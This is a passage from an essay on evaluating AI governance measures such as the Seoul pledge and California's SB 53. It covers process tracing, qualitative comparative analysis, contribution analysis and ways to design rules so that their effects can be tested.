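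The change of US administration provides a partial example. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Eighteen days later, OpenAI wrote in its *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) that it "remains committed" to the promises it had made at earlier summits. This statement is weaker evidence than what developers did over the following year, because it was easy to make and OpenAI made it just before meeting other governments in Paris.

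| Practice | After January 2025 | Pressure that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety frameworks | More companies began | The Seoul deadline, then European and Californian law |
| Testing with the US institute | OpenAI and Anthropic continued | The institute still existed, and the tests found real flaws |
| Promising to halt dangerous work | Several companies weakened their promises | Little, since SB 53 lets developers choose their own commitments |

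Developers kept publishing and testing without the old federal order, so it was not essential to either. They weakened their promises to halt, which were the hardest to keep and had the least outside support. This fits the view that outside pressure had been sustaining those promises. However, Anthropic rewrote its policy 13 months after the change in Washington, and competition had intensified in the meantime, which may also explain the revision. Here too, the missing evidence is an early draft, in this case one that mentions federal policy as a reason for the revision.

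Federal pressure alone does not explain the pauses well. By mid-2026, the federal government was testing models and restricting some of them again, but Trump still opposed a slowdown. In the week that OpenAI disclosed its September pause, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reports. OpenAI stayed paused until 1 October, and Anthropic delayed its own training two months later. Neither company needed the president's support to slow down, though both faced pressure from other politicians, the public and their own staff.

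Congress would create a cleaner test if it overrode state laws such as SB 53 without replacing them. Amodei opposed an attempt to do this in 2025. In May, OpenAI (2026) released a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices match Californian and European requirements, and said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. If Congress overrode SB 53, investigators could use the Frontier Governance Framework to identify the practices that only California required, then check which ones OpenAI kept.

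## Where does process tracing fall short, and what can fill the gaps?

Most of the estimates so far depend on someone's judgement of how likely a clue would be under each explanation. Reasonable changes to those judgements moved the probability that the frameworks existed because of the Seoul pledge from 20% to 63%. Critics of process tracing doubt that such numbers mean much. Even a sound conclusion about one company may not apply to another, or show how large the effect was.

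### Judging how likely a clue was

Sherry Zaks's rule for combining overlapping explanations failed, but Zaks's practical objection to Bayesian process tracing is harder to dismiss. Zaks argues that the method's advocates give too few clear instructions and too little warning about what happens when a user gets a step wrong. Bennett and colleagues replied with a much more positive letter that illustrated the method with an imaginary murder. Zaks then tried to solve a version of that murder by following their advice.

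The victim died one evening in the Echo Park neighbourhood of Los Angeles. A witness saw Adam's car nearby. Credit card receipts place Bertrand at a restaurant outside the city at 7:45. In a voicemail, Bertrand asked the victim to bring paperwork to an office near the scene by 7:30. Either Adam acted alone, or Bertrand did, or Bertrand lured the victim there for Adam to kill. Zaks gave the three explanations equal starting odds and estimated how likely each clue would be under each one.

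| Clue | Adam alone | Bertrand alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's car near the scene | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Bertrand's restaurant receipts | 0.14 | 0.005 | 0.14 |
| Bertrand's voicemail | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| **Probability after all three clues** | **8%** | **0.1%** | **92%** |

Zaks found this result alarming because it puts the probability of a conspiracy at 92%, although no evidence connects Adam with Bertrand or either of them with the killing itself.

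The arithmetic is correct, so any error is in the inputs. The car and the receipts are equally likely whether Adam acted alone or the two conspired, so the voicemail is the only evidence that makes conspiracy more probable than Adam acting alone. Zaks set the voicemail's probability at 0.60 to follow the letter's reasoning, but doubted that figure because leaving such a message is careless whether or not the killer has an accomplice. The equal starting odds are also doubtful, since they treat a conspiracy as just as common as a lone killer.

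| Change to the numbers | Probability that they conspired |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| The voicemail has a probability of 0.10 if they conspired | 66% |
| The conspiracy starts at 5% instead of 33% | 56% |
| Both changes | 17% |

Two debatable judgements can determine whether a conclusion looks nearly certain or unlikely. This supports Zaks's warning that the method can produce very confident conclusions from thin evidence. But it is also a reason to write the numbers down, because a detective who only said that the clues pointed to a conspiracy would have made the same two judgements without showing them to anyone.

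Some of Zaks's other difficulties have straightforward answers. One arises when the probability of a clue depends on something unknown. For example, Bertrand might have killed the victim alone and lent someone the credit card to create an alibi. Ordinary probability theory handles this by averaging over the possibilities. If there was a 10% chance that Bertrand arranged such an alibi, and a 90% chance of finding the receipts if he did, the overall probability of finding them if he acted alone would rise from 0.005 to about 0.09. The probability that he acted alone would then rise from 0.1% to 1.6%.

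Zaks also worried that each new explanation would multiply the number of comparisons. An intervention and eight rivals can form 36 pairs, but Bennett and colleagues show that an investigator needs only eight ratios, one for each rival against a single reference explanation. In the murder case, the conspiracy is 12 times as probable as Adam alone and 1,092 times as probable as Bertrand alone. Its probability is therefore:

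1 ÷ (1 + 1/12 + 1/1,092) = 0.92

The remaining disagreement is about how investigators should reason before they calculate. Bennett and colleagues advise asking which explanation makes a clue more likely. Zaks replies that investigators who start by comparing explanations may overlook good questions about each one, such as whether Adam lives nearby or whether Bertrand chose the place to frame Adam. An investigator can do both by listing such questions for each explanation before comparing them.

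The best remedy for unreliable likelihoods is to have several people estimate them separately and to publish the range. The investigator should also say which number the conclusion depends on most. If any estimates within the range would reverse the conclusion, the evidence is too weak to settle the question.

### What would have happened otherwise

The political scientist Keith Dowding is more sceptical, arguing in a chapter called *Process Tracing* that without a systematic way to measure how much each piece of evidence should count, Bayesian language is only a metaphor that justifies good detective work. This criticism is fair to the many studies that mention Bayes and never calculate anything, but less fair to the Chilean tax study, which put a rough number on every clue.

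Dowding's more important argument is that process tracing needs counterfactuals. Some process tracers say that they study "actual causation", meaning the steps that led to an outcome in one case, and do not need to ask what would have happened otherwise. Dowding gives the example of a pile-up in which a fourth car hits the third, which hits the second, which hits the first. An investigator can describe every collision in detail. But to explain why the first car is damaged, they must point to the speed of the fourth, and that is a claim about what would have happened if it had been going more slowly.

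A complete record of the steps from a pledge to a framework doesn't show what the company would have done without the pledge. A process-tracing study therefore also needs separate evidence about that, such as the company's earlier plans.

Dowding adds that a cause matters more if its effect would survive small changes in the circumstances. In the earlier example, the head of policy cited the pledge and saved the testing budget. If almost any manager would have raised the pledge, and almost any finance director would have given way, the pledge was a dependable cause. But if the head of policy nearly missed the meeting, the pledge saved the budget only by luck. An investigator can find out which by asking who else would have objected and checking how similar disputes in the company ended. The answer also helps predict whether the pledge would protect the budget next year.

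Dowding also describes the "honest detective's problem". Once the police have a prime suspect, it is efficient to look for evidence that would convict that person, so they become less likely to find evidence against anyone else. Naming rival explanations reduces this bias, but once one gains more support than the others, investigators may start to favour it. Anyone who studies a pledge is likely to begin with the pledge as the prime suspect. One remedy is to have part of the team work only on building the best case for another explanation.

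### From one company to many

Dowding argues that a single case can show whether a mechanism operated in that case but cannot test a general theory. For example, proof that the Seoul pledge prompted Microsoft's framework would not show that pledges usually prompt frameworks. To find patterns across companies, researchers need a method that works with few cases.

Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) was designed for this situation. Rubinson and Ragin (2025) write in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis for Qualitative Field Research* that it is best suited to 10 to 50 cases. Researchers choose an outcome and several conditions that might explain it, then sort the cases into a truth table with a row for every possible combination of conditions. The table below sorts 30 developers this way. The outcome is whether each had a safety framework on METR's list by December 2025, with xAI counted as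 having one. "Forum" means the Frontier Model Forum.

| Seoul pledge | White House pledge | Forum member | Developers | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 6 of 6 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia | 2 of 4 |
| Yes | No | No | 01.AI, G42, Magic, MiniMax, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu | 4 of 10 |
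| No | Yes | No | Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 0 of 6 |
| No | No | No | Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek | 0 of 4 |
| Yes | No | Yes | None | Unknown |
| No | Yes | Yes | None | Unknown |
| No | No | Yes | None | Unknown |

Researchers first look for necessary conditions, which are present whenever the outcome is. All 12 developers in the comparison that published a framework had signed the Seoul pledge, so signing has a "consistency" of 1.0 as a necessary condition, the highest possible. Adding the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a framework without signing, would lower this to 12 out of 13, or 0.92. Rubinson and Ragin would still call signing "almost always necessary", because 0.92 is above 0.9.

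But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published before they signed, so the pledge cannot have been necessary for them to publish. The table doesn't show this because it contains no dates. Rubinson and Ragin themselves stress that QCA only describes patterns, and that researchers must return to the individual cases to establish causes.

The next step is to find sufficient combinations, meaning those with which developers consistently publish. For companies, Rubinson and Ragin recommend counting a row as sufficient only if at least 80% of its cases show the outcome. Only the top row qualifies. The second and third rows are "contradictions", in which similar cases have different outcomes, and they show where to look more closely. Cohere and Nvidia published while IBM and Inflection did not, so a researcher might compare how each pair used its models, or check whether Inflection was still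 developing advanced models after Microsoft had hired most of its staff.

QCA software then simplifies the result. If two rows have the same outcome and differ in only one condition, that condition is irrelevant in that context and the software drops it. When only one row is successful, the software has no other successful row to compare it with unless the researcher makes assumptions about the empty ones. If the researcher assumes that any Forum member would have published, whatever it had signed, the explanation shrinks to Forum membership alone. If the researcher assumes nothing, the explanation remains the combination of Forum membership and both pledges.

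QCA cannot show whether the Seoul pledge mattered to Forum members, because every member signed both that pledge and the White House one. The counterfactual would be a member that signed the White House pledge but not the Seoul one, and that row of the truth table is empty.

*Between Complexity and Parsimony* (Ragin and Sonnett, 2004) distinguishes "easy" assumptions about empty rows from "difficult" ones. An easy assumption is that a successful combination would still succeed if a condition that researchers expect to help were added, while a difficult one is that it would still succeed if such a condition were removed. The claim that Forum members would have published without the Seoul pledge is a difficult assumption, so it needs evidence from inside the companies.

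### Why most of the rows stay empty

Each extra condition doubles the number of rows. Suppose a researcher studies 12 developers and adds two more conditions, such as whether a safety institute tests their models and whether they sell mainly to businesses. Five yes-or-no conditions produce 2⁵ = 32 rows. The 12 developers can fill at most 12 of them, so at least 20 would be empty. If the developers fell into rows at random, about 22 would be empty because some developers would share a row.

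Real cases cluster more than that, because conditions tend to go together. The largest American developers have signed most pledges, joined the same association and worked with the same institutes. Ragin and Sonnett re-examine Olav Schram Stokke's study of ten attempts to shame countries that broke international fishing agreements. With five conditions, the attempts filled only eight of the 32 rows. More cases would not necessarily fill the empty rows. In a dataset of 758 individuals, also with five conditions, eight rows remained empty and 13 of the other 24 contained almost 97% of the people.

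Stokke's study also shows how empty rows can mislead. In the simplest solution, shaming works if changing course is not inconvenient for the target, or if the target needs future deals under the agreement and faces political damage at home. Yet in every successful case, the critics could also point to recommendations from the agreement's scientific advisers. The software dropped this condition only because it could count combinations nobody had observed as successes. A watchdog that relied on the simplest solution might shame an AI developer without expert backing and wrongly expect it to work.

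Because there are so few developers, researchers should use no more than two or three conditions, record when each condition began, and treat the table as a guide to which companies to investigate. Counting each model release as a separate case would fill more rows, but releases by the same company are not independent.

### How much did the measure contribute?

Ministers who have paid for a programme usually want to know how large its effect was. Process tracing can show that a pledge influenced a decision without showing whether it mattered more than customers or competitors did.

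The evaluator John Mayne designed contribution analysis to be less demanding. It assumes that a change usually has several causes, and is used to assess whether the programme was plausibly one of them. The evaluator writes down how the programme should work and what could go wrong, gathers evidence on each step, and considers other influences. On Think Tanks' *Contribution analysis* quotes Mayne's conditions for inferring a contribution: the theory behind the programme is sound, its activities were carried out, the expected results followed, and the evaluator has taken other influences into account.

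The evaluator begins by checking whether the claim is worth testing. TASO's *Contribution analysis briefing* suggests asking what would show that the programme made a difference, and whether the expected contribution is plausible given the programme's size. BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* adds that finishing the analysis may not be worthwhile if a significant contribution is implausible. A pledge that asks companies to do what they already do could fail this check, saving months of interviews.

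For the Seoul pledge, the chain might be:

signature → published framework → firm thresholds → changed release decisions

The evidence is fairly good for the second step, at least on timing, but weak for the third and missing for the fourth. A contribution analysis would therefore show only a plausible contribution to what companies published. This is useful, but it is a lower standard than in most of the cases above, because a contribution can be plausible even if the company would have acted anyway.

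Mayne (2019), in *Assessing the Relative Importance of Causal Factors*, argues that the importance of each cause probably can't be expressed as a number. One reason is that when causes work together, their shares need not add up to 100%. If a developer would not have adopted its framework without both a pledge and a customer's contract, each was responsible for 100% of the framework, which gives a meaningless total of 200%.

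Ton, Mayne and colleagues report that most contribution analyses do not estimate how much of a change the programme caused, although the people who commission them often want that estimate. They say it is easy, "and not necessarily incorrect", to reply that this is impossible, but they also explore how far the method can be extended to give some sense of the programme's importance.

It helps to ask how large an effect was in units that people can check, such as how many months earlier the company published or how many of these clauses would otherwise be missing. Such questions have answers, at least in principle. Even an upper limit is informative, such as the eleven months estimated earlier for the Seoul pledge and the companies that SB 53 covers. Where one company released the same model in several countries, the gap between release dates directly estimates one kind of effect.

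### When several causes would each have been enough

When a pledge and a customer's demand would each have produced a framework on its own, the usual counterfactual test gives the odd result that neither had an effect.

Lawyers and philosophers use the NESS test, which Dowding describes, for such cases. Under this test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The pledge passes because the pledge and the company's ability to write a framework were together sufficient, and the ability alone was not. The customer's demand passes for the same reason. The test is good for deciding who deserves credit, but the framework would still have existed without the pledge.

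An investigator can still estimate the pledge's value as a backup. If there was a 20% chance that the customer would have dropped its demand, there was a 20% chance that the framework would have depended on the pledge. Evidence about how firm the demand was, such as whether the customer ever signed the contract, therefore helps with the estimate.

It also helps to assess overlapping measures as a group. California, New York and Illinois now have similar laws on safety frameworks. Companies might keep publishing their frameworks if any one of these laws were repealed, but stop if all three were. Someone who assessed each law separately could correctly find that repealing it would change nothing, and then wrongly advise repealing all three.

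### When companies act early

Companies often learn about a law long before it takes effect, so comparing their conduct before and after that date can miss most of the law's influence. Suppose a developer follows 6 of 12 practices when a bill first looks likely to pass, 10 when it takes effect and 11 a year later. The increase is five practices if counted from when the bill looked likely to pass, but only one if counted from the effective date. Some of the five may reflect an existing trend, so an investigator would also need figures from the years before the bill looked likely to pass.

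A company might also act early to avoid a duty, for example by rushing out a model in December before the duty begins in January. Releases would then fall in January, and the law would seem to have slowed them, even though part of the drop came from companies moving releases to December. Counting releases over the whole surrounding year would correct for this.

News about a bill provides a better test than its effective date, because news can suddenly change the chance that the bill becomes law. If a company's lawyers began drafting compliance documents when California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, and stopped when Governor Newsom vetoed it, the prospect of the law was probably the reason for the work. Dates in internal company records would show this. Failed bills are especially useful because they create no legal duty that could explain the work.

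### When nothing happens

A law's greatest success may be deterring a company from ever attempting a dangerous release. Outsiders would see nothing, whether the law deterred the company or the company was never tempted.

A clean record is therefore weak evidence of deterrence. Suppose that without the law, each release had a 5% chance of breaking its rules. The chance that 20 releases would all comply is then 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If the law deterred every breach, the chance would be 100%. Twenty clean releases would therefore multiply the odds that the law worked by only 2.8, even if we generously assume that outsiders would notice every breach.

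But deterrence can leave traces inside a company. Somebody may have proposed a release, and a lawyer may have written a memo against it. If the company then abandoned the plan, the memo is close to a smoking gun. An investigator should ask for rejected proposals as well as the reasons behind what the company did.

Legal thresholds can produce public evidence of how developers respond. If several developers trained models with slightly less computing power than SB 53's threshold and very few used slightly more, some were probably avoiding the law. This would show that the law influenced how much computing power they used, though not that it made their models safer. The pattern would reveal little about the largest developers, which are unlikely to give up a much better model to avoid paperwork.

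### Evaluators with ties to those they judge

Few people understand both frontier models and policy, and they often move between developers, governments, research institutes and funders. The Carnegie report on SB 53 by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues discloses such moves among its writers and advisers. Six of the 18 it names had changed affiliation by the time it appeared. Two joined Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, one joined the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, and the others went to Anthropic, OpenAI and California's emergency services office.

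None of these moves shows that anyone's judgement was biased, and any bias could go in different directions. Someone who hopes to work for a developer may be reluctant to call its policies ineffective, while someone hoping to join a regulator may tend to find that regulation works. A funder that has paid for years of work on safety frameworks may prefer to hear that they matter. Job offers can also come after the work is finished.

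When experts disclose their ties to developers, readers know to be careful, but not how much the ties affected the result. An evaluator could find out by having people with and without such ties score the same evidence. If those with ties gave a pledge a likelihood ratio of 2 and those without gave it 8, readers would see how much the result could depend on who did the scoring. Removing company names before scoring would also help, though an expert may recognise a famous policy from a single paragraph. A rule against working for an evaluated company for a year afterwards would reduce the temptation to favour it, but would put off some of the best candidates.

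### How to make the next measure testable

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may entrench bad policies, while waiting may leave society exposed. A government can ease the dilemma by acting in a way that lets it tell later whether the policy worked. The five features below would address most of the problems above.

| Feature | Problem it reduces | How it could fail |
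|---|---|---|
| Baseline survey | Nobody knows what companies were already doing or planning | Companies understate their plans to look responsive later |
| Staggered deadlines | All companies change at once | Later groups prepare early or copy the first |
| Tests registered in advance | Investigators fit their predictions to what they found | Vague predictions that any result would satisfy |
| Separate scorers | Evaluators have a stake in the answer | Everyone comes from the same small profession |
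| Access to internal records | Motives and rejected options stay hidden | Staff stop writing things down |

Suppose a government wants 12 developers to let outsiders test models before the developers' own staff use them. Before announcing anything, the government could ask each developer what testing it does now and what it has budgeted for the next year. A statistics office could collect the answers under a general legal power, as part of a broad survey that doesn't reveal the coming rule. Asking for budgets and dated plans would make the answers harder to distort. It would then be easy to identify a developer that had already planned outside tests.

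Next, the government could draw lots to divide the developers into three groups of four, with deadlines in January, May and September. Suppose that by the end of January exactly four developers have started outside testing, and they are the four with the January deadline. There are 495 ways to choose four developers from 12, so if the deadline made no difference, the chance of this match would be 1 in 495. The calculation holds even if developers copy one another, because the lots decided who got the January deadline. This is an advantage over the Seoul deadline, which was the same for everyone.

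If the later groups prepared early, the effect would look smaller than it is. Staggering would also leave some developers without a safeguard for eight months, so it suits reporting duties better than protection against an immediate danger. The government could require urgent duties of everyone at once and stagger only the less important ones.

Before the first deadline, the evaluators would publish the rival explanations, the evidence they expect under each, and rough likelihoods. They should also define failure, for example as fewer than two of the first four developers starting tests they had not already planned. This would protect them against the honest detective's problem and against pressure from a minister who wants good news. They could still add an unforeseen explanation, as long as they labelled it as a later addition.

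The people who estimate likelihoods should not have designed the rule, and ideally they should not yet know what the search found. A second team could score the documents with names and dates removed where the question allows.

Finally, the law could require developers to keep drafts, minutes and rejected proposals about the new duty for perhaps five years, and allow a small group of reviewers to read them. The reviewers would need the right to tell the public whenever a redaction affected their conclusions. To discourage staff from moving sensitive discussions to unrecorded calls, the law could bar officials from using these records to punish minor breaches. The law should not protect serious breaches this way, or companies could use the archive to hide them.

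A government that cannot afford all five should begin with the survey and the duty to keep records. Scorers can work years later, but by then nobody can recover a deleted draft or measure what companies were doing before they heard of the rule.
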